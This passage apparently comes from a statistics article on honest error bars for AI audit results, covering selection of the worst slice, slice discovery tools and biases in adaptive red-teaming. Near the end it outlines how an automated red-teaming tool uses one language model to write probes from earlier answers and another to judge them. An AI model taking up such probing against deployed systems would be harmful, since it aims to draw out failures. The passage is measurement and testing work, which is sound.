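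Sometimes nobody can say which slices might have been added to the list. Auerbach and colleagues show how misleading ordinary intervals can be in this case, using a simulated network in which every pair of members had the same chance of a link. A clustering algorithm found a "core" of 12 members in which 21% of pairs were linked, compared with 3% among the rest. The ordinary 95% intervals, 11.4% to 31.1% and 2.1% to 3.3%, don't overlap.

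Their remedy is to cover every possible pair of groups above some minimum share of the network. One of their two intervals replaces 1.96 with

√[1.39 × (N₁ + N₂) − 2 ln(α/2)]

where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two sets from which the groups come. For two sets of 100 members, this is about 17 standard errors. Such an interval can still be informative in a network, because 100 members on each side form 10,000 pairs. The running example has only 200 cases in a slice, and 17 standard errors would be 46 points. For groups that an auditor discovers in the data, Cherian and Candès recommend data splitting.

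## Conditioning on the slice having come out worst

The Bonferroni interval for the worst slice is 9.2% to 26.8% in both variants of the running example, even though the slice has two more failures than the runner-up in variant A and twelve more in variant B. Conditional intervals depend on the size of this gap.

### Cutting off the bell curve at the runner-up

Suppose the slices' observed rates are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a known standard error. Let X be the observed rate of one slice, p its true rate and σ its standard error, and let l be the highest observed rate among the other slices. With l held fixed, this slice comes out worst exactly when X is above l. Among the audits in which it does, X follows only the part of the bell curve above l, scaled up so that its area is 1. Statisticians call this a truncated normal distribution. If Φ(t) is the area under the standard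 bell curve to the left of t, then

P(X ≥ x, given X > l) = [1 − Φ((x − p)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((l − p)/σ)]

The numerator is the chance that the slice comes out worst with a rate of at least x, and the denominator is the chance that it comes out worst with any rate. The ratio rises with p. The 95% interval runs from the p that makes the ratio 2.5% to the p that makes it 97.5%.

The auditor holds l fixed because the cut-off would otherwise depend on the unknown true rates of the other slices. Neufeld and colleagues describe this as conditioning on more than the selection requires. The interval is still valid, because if it is right 95% of the time for every value of l, it is also right 95% of the time overall.

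The next table applies the formula to 36 failures in 200, treating the standard error of 2.7 points as known.

| Runner-up's failures | Lead in standard errors | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.18 | −37% to 21.8% |
| 34 (variant A) | 0.37 | −9.5% to 22.7% |
| 32 | 0.74 | 3.9% to 23.1% |
| 29 | 1.29 | 9.3% to 23.3% |
| 24 (variant B) | 2.21 | 11.9% to 23.3% |

In variant B, the interval is nearly the same as the ordinary one, 12.7% to 23.3%. In variant A, the lower limit is negative and therefore uninformative, since a failure rate can't be below zero. The upper limit is still useful and slightly below the ordinary one. The conditional lower limit exceeds Bonferroni's 9.2% only if the slice leads by at least seven failures.

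Setting the probability in the same formula to 50% and solving for p gives a corrected estimate, which is too high in half of all audits and too low in the other half. The corrected estimate is 18.0% in variant B, a negligible correction, but 13.6% in variant A.

### Why a narrow lead ruins the lower limit

If a slice's true rate is far below *l*, the runner-up's observed rate, the slice can come out worst only by extreme luck. When it does, its lead is usually narrow, because the bell curve falls steeply that far from its center. If the true rate is *a* standard errors below *l*, with *a* large, the average lead in those cases is about 1/*a* standard errors. Therefore, when the observed lead is narrow, the data can't rule out a very low true rate.

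In variant A, a true rate of −9.5% would be 9.7 standard errors below the runner-up's 17%. (A negative rate is impossible, but the bell curve allows it.) If a slice with that true rate came out worst, it would lead the runner-up by 0.3 points on average, and by 1 point or more 2.5% of the time, which is why the formula gives −9.5%.

Kivaranovic and Leeb (2019), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, proved that the average length of such an interval is infinite whenever the distribution is cut off on at least one side. When the lead g is small, the interval's length is roughly 3.7σ²/g. Halving the lead doubles the length, but leads that small are only half as common. Audits with leads between 0.25 and 0.5 points therefore add about as much to the average length as those with leads between 0.5 and 1 point. Each further halving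 of the range adds about the same amount again, so the average is infinite. The length that only one audit in N exceeds grows at least in proportion to N.

An interval with an infinite average length can still be short most of the time. In simulations with 2, 10 and 50 candidates, Andrews and colleagues found that the conditional interval had a shorter median length than the simultaneous interval once the best candidate's true value was more than four standard errors above the rest.

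Their reanalysis of the charity experiment shows how much a near-tie can widen the conditional interval in real data. The experiment compared 37 versions of a fundraising letter. The best version raised $1.52 per recipient and the next $1.51, with standard errors of $0.35 and $0.46. The ordinary interval for the best letter was $0.83 to $2.20. The conditional interval was −$47.66 to $1.42, which includes impossible values because donations can't be negative.

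### Overlapping slices and other selection rules

If slices overlap, their observed rates are correlated, and changing one slice's rate shifts the others. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact Post-Selection Inference, with Application to the Lasso*, showed that the distribution is still a truncated normal. Their result, known as the polyhedral lemma, also covers any selection rule made of linear inequalities. (A region bounded by flat surfaces is a polyhedron, and each inequality supplies one surface.)

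Let y be the list of all observed rates, which follow a joint bell curve with covariance matrix Σ. The matrix A and the list b describe the selection event as Ay ≤ b, with one inequality per row. For "slice 1 came out worst", the rows are y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0, y₃ − y₁ ≤ 0 and so on. The quantity of interest is a weighted sum ηᵀy, which here is just y₁. The proof splits y into two parts:

c = Ση / (ηᵀΣη)

z = y − c × ηᵀy

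c shows how much each rate tends to move when ηᵀy moves by one unit. z is what remains after removing that movement, so it is uncorrelated with ηᵀy, and for bell curves that means independent. Substituting y = z + c × ηᵀy into row j of the inequalities gives

(Ac)_j × ηᵀy ≤ b_j − (Az)_j

Dividing by (Ac)_j gives an upper limit for ηᵀy if (Ac)_j is positive and a lower limit if it is negative. The largest lower limit is the cut-off V⁻, and the smallest upper limit is the cut-off V⁺. Both depend only on z, so if the auditor holds z fixed, ηᵀy follows a bell curve cut off at V⁻ and V⁺. For independent slices, V⁻ is the runner-up's rate and there is no upper cut-off, as before.

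When slices are positively correlated, the cut-off is lower than the runner-up's rate. Suppose the top two slices in variant A share half their cases, giving a correlation of about 0.5, and no other slice comes close. Lowering the worst slice's rate by 1 point also lowers the runner-up's by half a point, so the worst slice, which leads by 1 point, would remain the worst until its rate fell by 2 points. In general, the distance to the cut-off is the lead divided by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The cut-off here is 16% instead of 17%, and the interval becomes 3.9% to 23.1%.

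An auditor can add other conditions in the same way. If the auditor reports the worst slice only when its rate exceeds 15%, the cut-off is the higher of 15% and the runner-up's rate.

Lee and colleagues developed the lemma for the lasso, a regression method that keeps some variables and drops the rest. In a diabetes dataset, it kept four variables. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals were almost the same as the unadjusted ones, while splitting the data in half widened the intervals by a factor of √2. One variable was no longer significant after the correction.

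Some rules consist of several polyhedra, which can make the interval much shorter. Suppose the auditor had decided beforehand to report whichever slice was furthest from 12% in either direction. In variant A, with the best slice at 7%, the reported slice had to come in either above 17% or below 7%. A slice with a very low true rate would nearly always have been selected for being unusually good, so an observed rate of 18% is now strong evidence against one. The interval is 10.5% to 22.7%. This is consistent with Kivaranovic and Leeb's theorem, which gives a finite limit on the length when the distribution extends without limit in both directions. The shorter interval is valid only if the auditor really would have reported an unusually good slice. Otherwise, the lower limit is still −9.5%.

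### The same test with p-values

For independent slices, Sood gives a much simpler version of the conditional test. The auditor calculates a one-sided p-value for each slice against the limit and declares the slice with the smallest one over the limit if

smallest p-value ≤ α × second-smallest p-value

If a slice's true rate is exactly at the limit, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Given that it is the smallest of the slices' p-values, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and the second-smallest, so it has a 5% chance of falling in the lowest 5% of that range. If the true rate is below the limit, small p-values are less likely, and Sood proves that the test remains valid for all the common kinds of p-value.

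With α at 5%, the test finds a violation only if the worst slice's p-value is at most one-twentieth of the runner-up's. Against a limit of 10%, the two smallest p-values in variant A were 0.0004 and 0.0015. Their ratio is about a quarter, so the test doesn't find a violation. In variant B the runner-up's p-value is about 0.20, which makes the ratio 0.002, and the test does find one. Bonferroni finds a violation in both variants.

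Conditioning therefore doesn't always give a more powerful test. If 39 slices have true rates exactly at the limit, the smallest of their p-values averages 1/40, so the one remaining slice needs a p-value of about α/40, much as under Bonferroni. Conditioning is more powerful when most slices are well below the limit, because their p-values are then close to 1.

An auditor who finds the first slice over the limit can then compare the second-smallest p-value with the third-smallest, and so on until a comparison fails. Sood shows that the chance of any false finding in the sequence is still at most α. But the test applies only to the slice with the smallest p-value, which may not be the one with the highest rate if the slices differ in size.

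### The hybrid interval

Andrews and colleagues proved that no other estimates with the same conditional error rates come closer to the true value, on average, than the ends of the conditional interval. To improve on variant A, the auditor therefore has to weaken the guarantee or change how the slice is picked.

Their hybrid interval weakens the guarantee. The auditor first computes simultaneous intervals for all slices with a small error allowance β, such as 0.5% out of the total of 5%. For the worst slice in the running example, this interval extends 3.84 standard errors each way, from 7.6% to 28.4%. The auditor then repeats the conditional calculation with one more condition, namely that the true rate lies inside that simultaneous interval. For each candidate rate p, the bell curve now has a cut-off on both sides:

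max(l, p − 3.84σ) ≤ X ≤ p + 3.84σ

The extra condition fails in at most 0.5% of audits. To keep the total error at 5%, the auditor lowers the second step's error rate to (α − β)/(1 − β), or 4.52%.

The hybrid interval can't extend beyond the simultaneous one. It is 7.6% to 22.8% in variant A and 11.7% to 23.4% in variant B. For the charity letters it was $0.19 to $1.47, which excludes negative donations.

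The hybrid interval's drawback is that its coverage is only unconditional. As with Bonferroni, coverage is lowest when a slice with a fairly low true rate came out worst by luck. Variant A may be such a case, and the hybrid improves most on the conditional interval in these cases.

The hybrid doesn't always beat Bonferroni either. In variant A its upper limit is 4 points lower, but its lower limit is also lower, at 7.6% against Bonferroni's 9.2%, which makes it less useful for showing harm. Sood also compared the hybrid with a simple alternative, which is to divide the error allowance between a conditional and a simultaneous bound and report the better one. The hybrid was always at least as good, but its gain in power was not appreciable in any simulated setting.

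### Picking the slice partly at random

Bakshi and colleagues keep conditional coverage and change the selection instead. A computer picks the slice at random, with probabilities that strongly favour high observed rates. For a single slice, the probability of picking slice j is

exp(X_j / (τs)) / Σ_i exp(X_i / (τs))

where s is the standard deviation of the observed rates across slices and τ, the temperature, controls the amount of randomness. As τ approaches zero, the rule almost always picks the slice with the highest rate. Computer scientists call this kind of rule the exponential mechanism.

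The temperature also limits how much the auditor loses by not simply taking the worst slice. The loss, or regret, is the highest observed rate minus the picked slice's observed rate. For K slices,

average regret / s ≤ τ × ln K

The auditor chooses an acceptable average loss q, in units of s, and sets τ = q / ln K. Bakshi and colleagues used q = 1 in their simulations. With q = 1 and 40 slices, τ is 0.27. If s, the standard deviation of the observed rates, is 2.3 points, then τs is about 0.6 points and the average loss is at most 2.3 points.

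That bound is very cautious. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rule can pick only the top two slices and that the auditor fixes τs at 0.6 points in advance. In variant A, the rule picks the worst slice 84% of the time and the runner-up 16%, for an average loss of 0.16 points. In variant B, it almost always picks the worst slice.

To compute the interval, the auditor multiplies the bell curve for X by the probability that the rule would have picked this slice at each value of X, holding the other slices' rates fixed. This probability is known exactly because the computer picked the slice using a known formula. The sharp cut-off at the runner-up's rate becomes a gradual slope. The slice could now have been picked even with a rate far below the runner-up's, so a narrow lead no longer suggests an extremely low true rate. If the rule picks the worst slice in variant A, the interval is about 4.7%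 to 22.5%. At this temperature, the lower limit is never more than 17.6 points below the observed rate, however narrow the lead.

| Method | Variant A | Variant B | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.7% to 23.3% | 12.7% to 23.3% | Not valid after selection |
| Bonferroni | 9.2% to 26.8% | 9.2% to 26.8% | Simultaneous |
| Conditional | −9.5% to 22.7% | 11.9% to 23.3% | Conditional |
| Hybrid | 7.6% to 22.8% | 11.7% to 23.4% | Unconditional |
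| Randomized selection | 4.7% to 22.5% | 11.9% to 23.3% | Conditional |

In their main illustration, Bakshi and colleagues found that intervals from the polyhedral lemma were on average 496% longer than their own. The design was unfavorable to the older polyhedral method. The procedure selected three of 20 candidates, and one candidate with a true value of zero had a much noisier estimate than the rest, so it was often selected by chance. A simulation with yes-or-no outcomes, ten candidates and 100 cases per candidate is closer to an audit. In that simulation, the polyhedral intervals were 70% longer when the candidates were close together and 19% longer when the best were well separated.

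None of these percentages is very stable. If the true average length is infinite, the average in a simulation depends on its few longest intervals, and more repetitions would tend to raise it. Comparing median lengths would have been fairer.

The auditor should fix the random seed before seeing any results, as with data splitting, and should also fix the temperature rule. If someone reran the draw because they disliked the slice it picked, the formula would no longer describe the selection.

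### What has to be true in an audit

The conditional calculation depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where it describes failure counts worst. It also treats the standard error as fixed at 2.7 points, but a slice with a true failure rate of 1% would have a standard error of only 0.7 points. For independent slices, the auditor can avoid both problems by using exact binomial probabilities. In variant A, the slice had to have at least 35 failures to win outright, so the lower end p_L satisfies

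P(36 or more failures, given 35 or more, if the true rate is p_L) = 2.5%

and the upper end uses 36 or fewer failures in the same way. The interval is 0.5% to 23.2%. It stays within the possible range, but its lower end is just as uninformative as −9.5%. In variant B, the exact interval is 12.3% to 24.0%, slightly better at the lower end than the normal calculation suggested.

Changing the distribution doesn't remove the difficulty. Sood applied the conditional method to the failure times of 100 car engines, modelled with the exponential distribution, and compared two engines at a time. The conditional lower bound was zero in all 1,000 comparisons, while the simultaneous bound was never zero. Sood suspects that the exponential model was a poor fit. Rare outcomes also made the normal approximation less accurate in the charity experiment, where only about 20 of the roughly 930 recipients of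 each letter gave anything. In simulations based on those data, the corrected estimates were somewhat too low, although the conditional and hybrid intervals covered the true value 97% of the time.

An underestimated standard error also makes the lead look more decisive than it is. Suppose each slice in variant B has 8 templates with 25 variants, so the standard error is 5.0 points. The lead of 6 points is then only 1.2 standard errors, and the conditional interval becomes 1.1% to 27.8%. Without correction for selection, the lower end would be 8.2%. Slices that overlap or share templates also require estimates of the correlations. Andrews and colleagues proved that estimated variances and correlations are good enough in large samples, but only for a fixed number of candidates. The proof may not cover an audit with hundreds of small slices.

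As with data carving, the auditor has to write down the full selection rule, including the metric, the minimum slice size, the treatment of ties and any threshold for reporting. Neufeld and colleagues warn that deriving the conditional distribution is slow and must be repeated for each new kind of selection. After unrecorded exploration or in adaptive red-teaming, there may be no fixed rule to describe.

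Leaving out one step of the selection can make the interval badly wrong. Suppose the auditor of variant B measured two kinds of failure, harmful answers and unjustified refusals, and reported harmful answers because their worst slice looked worse. The worst slice for refusals had 35 failures in 200, so the real runner-up is at 17.5%, not 12%. If the two rates are independent, the correct conditional interval is −37% to 21.8%, but a report that mentions only harmful answers would give 11.9% to 23.3%. An auditor who recorded both metrics can include all 80 rates in the calculation, using the polyhedral lemma if they are correlated.

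An auditor can also choose the minimum slice size after seeing the results. Suppose the auditor sees a slice with 12 failures in 50 cases, or 24%, decides that it is too small and sets the minimum at 100. The slice with 36 failures in 200 now comes out worst, but only because the auditor removed a competitor after seeing its result. A minimum fixed in advance would only have determined which slices were compared. The auditor can't correct for the later choice by conditioning on another inequality, because nobody knows which minimum the auditor would have chosen if the small slice had had a failure rate of 10%. A confirmation sample would still give a valid interval.

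## Slices that an algorithm builds from the errors

So far, the auditor has known the slices before seeing which cases failed. Slice discovery tools instead search the results for groups of cases in which the system does badly, so the failures determine both each slice's boundaries and which slice is worst.

Some tools grow a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the cases in two at the cut-off that best separates large errors from small ones. Others convert each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together, and look for clusters with many errors. Newer tools use a language model to describe where the system might fail, then look for matching cases.

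### The slices a tree could have reported

Suppose an audit records user age and prompt length, with four possible cut-offs for each. A decision tree splits the cases by age and then splits both groups by length, so it reports four slices. The worst slice, users over 65 with prompts of more than 100 words, has 36 failures in 200 cases.

With different failures, the tree would have reported different slices. There are 92 possible slices: 16 with a single condition (two sides for each of the eight cut-offs), 64 that combine an age condition with a length condition, and 12 that lie between two cut-offs for the same quantity. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (León and Anderson, 2026) gives an upper limit of 136 for the same set-up, which includes redundant and contradictory pairs of conditions. A Bonferroni correction for the four reported slices gives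 an interval of 11.2% to 24.8%, but doesn't account for the search. Correcting for all 92 does, and gives 8.6% to 27.4%.

Most trees can split the data in far more ways. Neufeld and colleagues simulated 200 cases with 20 measurements each. A cut-off can fall between any two neighbouring values, so there are 20 × 199 = 3,980 options for the first split. They grew trees with one split, took the group with the higher average and put an ordinary 90% interval around that average. When none of the measurements mattered, the interval contained the true value in only 36% of 2,000 datasets. When one measurement mattered a lot, the interval contained the true value in 91% of datasets, because the tree then found the same split almost every time.

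*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) made an early attempt to account for the search. Its tool, Slice Finder, tests slices one at a time, starting with large ones that have few conditions. It begins with a small allowance of error probability, uses some on each test and adds more whenever it finds a problem. This method, called alpha-investing, limits the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries, and it doesn't require the number of tests to be set in advance. But Slice Finder tests only slices whose observed gap is already large, and it tests them on the same cases used to measure that gap, so the p-values are too small. Its tree option adds a further problem because the errors also determine the splits.

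### Clusters of inputs and clusters of errors

An auditor can cluster the test prompts by their embeddings without looking at which ones failed. If this produces 40 clusters and the auditor reports the worst, a correction for 40 is enough, as it is with 40 named slices, because different failures would have changed the ranking but not the clusters. The cluster boundaries still depend slightly on which prompts were in the test. Forming the clusters on a separate set of prompts removes that dependence, and the auditor doesn't have to run those prompts through the system. The auditor also has to fix the number of clusters in advance, since trying several numbers until a bad cluster appears would make the choice of clusters depend on the failures.

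If the failures help to shape the clusters, correcting for 40 clusters is far too small a correction. Flat boundaries in a 768-dimensional embedding, a common size, have a VC dimension of 769. So for practically any 200 prompts, some flat boundary separates the 36 failures from the 164 successes, whichever 36 prompts fail. A simultaneous bound that covered every such slice would be too loose to be informative.

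*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) clusters only the cases that the model got wrong, so every slice has an observed failure rate of 100%, whatever the true rate is. These slices may help explain the errors, but an auditor can't estimate a failure rate without also counting the successes.

### Conditioning on the tree

For a tree, the conditional calculation must keep only the outcomes for which the algorithm would have built the same slice. In the simulated trees, the algorithm chose the first split over 3,979 alternatives and each later split over its own set of alternatives.

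Neufeld and colleagues included this method in the simulation where they varied the share of data used for the search. Each tree had two levels and four final groups. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of three strengths of the true differences and computed 90% intervals for the group averages. Conditioning and splitting both reached 90% coverage at every strength, while the ordinary interval reached it only when the differences were strong.

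Conditioning recovered the true groups better than data splitting did, because the tree could use all the data. But when the differences between groups were weak, some of its intervals were extremely wide or infinite. As the differences grew, the median width of its intervals fell below that of the intervals from data splitting, which stayed about the same. A third method chooses the tree's splits partly at random, much as the exponential mechanism picks a single slice. It avoided the extreme widths, and it gave narrower intervals than data splitting when the two methods recovered the groups equally well.

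These results don't transfer directly to an audit. Apart from splitting, the valid methods assumed normally distributed outcomes with a known variance, which yes-or-no failures don't have.

Conditioning on clusters can be fragile. Neufeld and colleagues tried an existing version on 1,000 blood cells of a single type, dividing them into two clusters and testing 1,000 genes for differences between the clusters. The p-values were roughly what they should be if there were no differences, but they became much worse when the dataset was assembled slightly differently. The results were also sensitive to the random seed used to start the clustering.

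### Perturbing the results and selecting again

León and Anderson estimate the effect of the search by repeating it on slightly altered results. They developed the method for clinical trials, where researchers look for a group of patients whom a treatment harms. For failure rates, it works as follows:

1. List every candidate slice and calculate its failure rate.
2. Select a slice by a fixed rule, such as the highest rate.
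3. Give each case a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1, and use the same weights to calculate a perturbation for every slice.
4. Add the perturbations to the observed rates and apply the rule again, which may select a different slice.
5. Record the new winner's perturbation plus the original winner's.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a few thousand times, and subtract the average recorded sum from the original winner's observed rate.
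7. Calculate a standard error from the same repetitions, and extend the interval 1.96 standard errors each way.

If w_i is the weight of case i, y_i is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and ȳ_g is the observed rate of slice g with n_g cases, the perturbation is

D_g = (1/n_g) × Σ w_i × (y_i − ȳ_g), summed over the cases in g

Its standard deviation equals the slice's ordinary standard error. Overlapping slices move together because they share cases and therefore weights. The new winner's perturbation is positive on average, since a slice often wins because its perturbation raised it, and this average estimates the winner's curse. The original winner's perturbation averages about zero, so it barely changes the estimate, but it brings the slice's ordinary sampling error into the interval. The squared standard error is

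V = Σ_i [covariance of w_i with the sum recorded in step 5]²

minus a small correction for the limited number of repetitions. If only the top two slices in the running example could win, the method would lower the observed 18% to about 16.5% in variant A and 17.7% in variant B.

The correction is incomplete when many slices have similar true rates. Chance has already spread out their observed rates, so the slices are further apart when the method repeats the selection than they were originally, and the method underestimates the effect of luck. León and Anderson's formula for the remaining bias implies that the method removes 1/√2 of the bias, or 71%, when all the true rates are equal. With 40 slices that each have a true rate of 12%, about 1.5 of the 5 points of bias would remain.

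Coverage is therefore approximate when two or more slices are nearly tied for worst. The estimate's error then no longer follows a bell curve, and coverage reaches 95% only if the remaining bias is small compared with the interval's width. When one slice is clearly the worst, the interval has at least its nominal coverage in large samples. The list of candidate slices also has to be independent of the outcomes. If a machine-learning model uses the outcomes to propose candidates, the method ignores the chance that other data would have led to different ones. The rule also has to rank slices by the same figure that the report gives.

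In simulated trials, León and Anderson planted a subgroup in which the treatment had no effect, while it helped everyone else. An exhaustive search overstated the subgroup's hazard ratio, which compares the rate of bad outcomes with and without treatment, by 63% on average. After the correction, the estimate was 6.6% too low, and 98% of the intervals contained the true value for the subgroup that the search had actually found. But the search flagged a harmful subgroup in 66% of these trials, and correcting the estimate does not prevent such false alarms.

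On data from a breast cancer trial, the corrected hazard ratio for the subgroup found by the exhaustive search was 1.44. A full bootstrap, which repeats the search on resampled patients, gave 1.94. The two estimates should agree in large samples, so this subgroup was probably too small for the approximation.

The search also included a check that looks like replication, keeping a subgroup only if the harm appeared in both halves of at least 90% of random half-splits. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (León and Anderson, 2026) shows that this roughly amounts to requiring the estimate from all the data to be at least 1.645 standard errors above the limit. In an audit where all 40 slices have a true rate of 12%, the worst slice typically shows 17%. It would exceed 12% in both halves of about 94% of random splits, so it would pass. León and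 Anderson therefore calculate how large the highest score on the whole list would be by chance and raise the threshold to match.

### Building on one sample, measuring on another

Data splitting also works for these slices, as long as the finished rule can assign a new case to a slice without knowing whether the model failed on it. A decision tree that uses only the user's age and the length of the prompt can do this.

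*Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (Kuriabov, Tong and Li, 2026) uses one sample to build a tree of patient subgroups, with help from a black-box model and artificial data labelled by that model. It then estimates the treatment effect in each subgroup from another sample, so the intervals are valid however good the black-box model is. In an HIV trial where standard tests found no sign that the effect differed between patients, the method reported no subgroups, while competing tree methods reported several.

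An auditor who reports whichever of the tree's slices looks worst in the second sample is again picking the highest of several noisy rates. Kuriabov and colleagues correct for this with a bootstrap. A Bonferroni correction also works, and it only has to cover the slices in the finished tree. Correcting for four slices is enough here, although it was too little when the auditor grew the tree and estimated the rates on the same cases.

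Splitting the data can fail when the slices are clusters. Biologists often group cells by the activity of their genes and then test whether those same genes differ between the groups. Neufeld and colleagues point out that assigning new cells to the groups requires the same measurements that the researchers want to test. An auditor avoids this problem by assigning new prompts to clusters using only their embeddings. If assigning a prompt requires knowing whether that prompt failed, the new sample no longer gives an independent measurement.

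### A slice's members and its description

A discovery tool typically outputs a set of cases, which auditors then describe in a report, but the set can have a very different failure rate from all the cases that fit the description. Suppose the tool returns 20 prompts, all medical questions in Tamil, and 15 of them failed. If the audit contains 200 such questions with 24 failures, the failure rate is 75% in the tool's set but 12% among all the cases that fit the description. Because the tool selected its set for errors, reporting the set's failure rate with even an accurate description can greatly overstate the problem.

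Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people draw correct conclusions from such slices. For a model that detects objects in photographs, they produced slices with Domino and PlaneSpot, two leading tools of the time that take errors into account when clustering images, and with a baseline that showed random errors. Fifteen computer science students saw 12 slices each, with up to 20 images per slice, and described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then searched for images matching each description and found enough to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

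| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted most of the images shown were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions of the tools' slices that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. The three people who saw each slice all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the tools' slices.

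The checks were noisy because some used only 15 images, which gives a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. The matching images also came from the same collection that the tools had searched, so some of the chance variation that affected the original results may have affected the checks too.

CB-SLICE, a newer tool, verifies its slices by ranking them on how similar their members are and how consistently the model mislabels them. Johnson and colleagues measured coherence differently, but their results are still a reason not to treat such a ranking as evidence of a high failure rate.

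*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with descriptions of situations in which an image system might fail, which a language model proposes based on the task and captions of sample images. A second model scores how well each image region fits each description, and the method keeps a description if errors become more common as the score rises. This can filter out descriptions that don't match the failures, but the main version of the test uses the steepest slope found in any stretch of the data, and the steepest of many noisy slopes is biased upward. Selection among the descriptions is easier to correct for. If the auditor keeps the failures out of the captions and prompts, the descriptions form a fixed list, and the auditor can measure the failure rate for each one and correct for the length of the list.

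To measure the failure rate for a described slice on a confirmation sample, someone has to decide which new cases fit the description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that uses a language model to make these decisions. In the paper's example, a developer suspects that a filter for toxic comments treats text about Muslims unfairly. A keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey, while the language model includes some of them. Whether those comments belong in the slice is debatable, and including them can change the measured failure rate. If the system fails on 18% of cases that fit a description and 10% of those that don't, and a fifth of the selected cases don't fit, the measured rate will be around 16.4%. The auditor should therefore have people check a random sample of the membership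 decisions without seeing which cases failed.

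## Which assumptions adaptive red-teaming breaks

A slice discovery tool searches existing results, while members of an adaptive red team also determine which results are collected, because they write each probe after reading the system's earlier answers. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft Research tool that automates this process. In each round, the tool picks a risk category, usually favouring those that have produced serious failures. One language model writes a probe based on earlier results, the system under test answers, and another model judges the answer. In every comparison they could make, the tool found a higher failure rate than replaying a fixed set of prompts. But they warn that these rates don't estimate how often the system fails in use, because the tool is designed to concentrate on weaknesses it has already found.

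The methods for fixed audits rest on five assumptions, and an adaptive exercise can break all of them.

| Assumption | Methods that need it | Would a full log save them? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of slices | Simultaneous bounds | Only if the list predates the results |
| A recorded selection rule | Conditional intervals, data carving | Only if known formulas made every choice |
| Cases chosen without regard to earlier results | The ordinary interval for one slice, and random data splitting | Partly, by showing what the team fixed before each answer |
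| A sample size set in advance | The ordinary interval for one slice | Only if the team wrote down a stopping rule beforehand |
| Probes sampled from a defined population | Every method | No |

### Lists and rules that nobody wrote down

A simultaneous bound needs a list of everything the team might have reported. A log contains the framings the team tried, but not those it would have tried if the answers had been different. CART partly avoids this problem because its user sets the risk categories and attack strategies before the run. With 20 categories and 10 strategies, a Bonferroni correction for all 200 combinations would cover whichever one the team reported, but not a narrower slice that someone notices in the transcripts afterwards.

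Conditional intervals and data carving require a known selection rule. CART chooses categories by a formula, so an analyst with the settings and the random seed could work out how likely each choice was. But CART uses a language model to write the probes after reading earlier responses, and nobody can list the responses that would have led it to write the same probes. The same is true of a human tester following a hunch.

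### Probes that depend on earlier answers

Suppose a red team tries each new framing on 10 requests. If at least two produce a harmful answer, the team tries 10 more, and otherwise it drops the framing. Every framing has a true failure rate of 12%. Exact binomial calculation gives these averages:

| Probes counted | Average observed failure rate |
|---|---|
| All probes of a framing, averaged over all framings | 9.9% |
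| All 20 probes, for framings the team continued | 18.0% |
| The second 10 probes only | 12.0% |

The first average is too low because the team drops a framing that happens to produce no failures early on, leaving its rate at 0%, while a framing that happens to start with many failures gets more probes, which pull its rate back down. The average for continued framings is too high because the team continued them for their high early failure counts. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) describes these two opposing biases in bandit algorithms, which give more trials to options that have done well so far.

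If the team also logged the framings it dropped, an analyst could divide all failures by all probes. In this example, the result would be close to 12% over a long exercise, but only because every framing has the same failure rate. If the rates differed, the result would be an average weighted towards the framings the team chose to pursue.

Randomly splitting the finished transcript doesn't help either. A random half of the 20 probes for a continued framing also averages 18%, because both halves contain some of the early probes that led the team to continue. Splitting by time works because the second 10 probes didn't affect that decision.

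Larger samples don't always solve the problem. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, proved that with standard bandit algorithms, if no single option is best, the distribution of the ordinary estimate doesn't approach a bell curve as the sample grows. Ordinary intervals can therefore contain the true value less often than they should. Near-ties also cause trouble in variant A of the running example.

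Stopping early also biases the results. If a team stops at the first harmful answer and reports one failure out of the number of probes used, the reported rate averages 29% when the true rate is 12%. Checking the results repeatedly causes a milder version of this problem. If a team computes an ordinary 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, at least one of those intervals misses the true rate in about 19% of exercises. If the team keeps checking for long enough, an interval will eventually miss the true rate.

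If the team's log contains a stopping rule written in advance, such as "stop at the tenth failure", the analysis can still be valid because a statistician can calculate the probabilities under that rule. If the team stopped when it felt it had seen enough, it needs a method that stays valid no matter when testing stops, such as an e-process.

### Using only the last batch

Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, study how much of the data from an adaptive experiment an analyst can use. The experimenter compares several options in batches, using earlier results to decide what share of the trials in each batch each option will get. Earlier results can also determine when to stop and which option to report.

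Conditional coverage requires that, among all repetitions with the same stopping time, the same shares and the same reported option, 95% of the intervals contain that option's true value. An ordinary 95% interval computed from the last batch alone meets this requirement if, before collecting that batch, the experimenter decides that it will be the last and chooses which option to report. The earlier choices can follow any rule, including human judgement that nobody can fully explain.

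If the experimenter can make these choices in any way, no method with this guarantee can do better. Suppose an interval for option A has less than 95% coverage after some set of earlier results, E. An experimenter could report A after E and report B otherwise. Coverage among the experiments that report A would then be below 95%, which breaks the guarantee. The interval must therefore have 95% coverage for every possible set of earlier results, so those results can't contribute any evidence.

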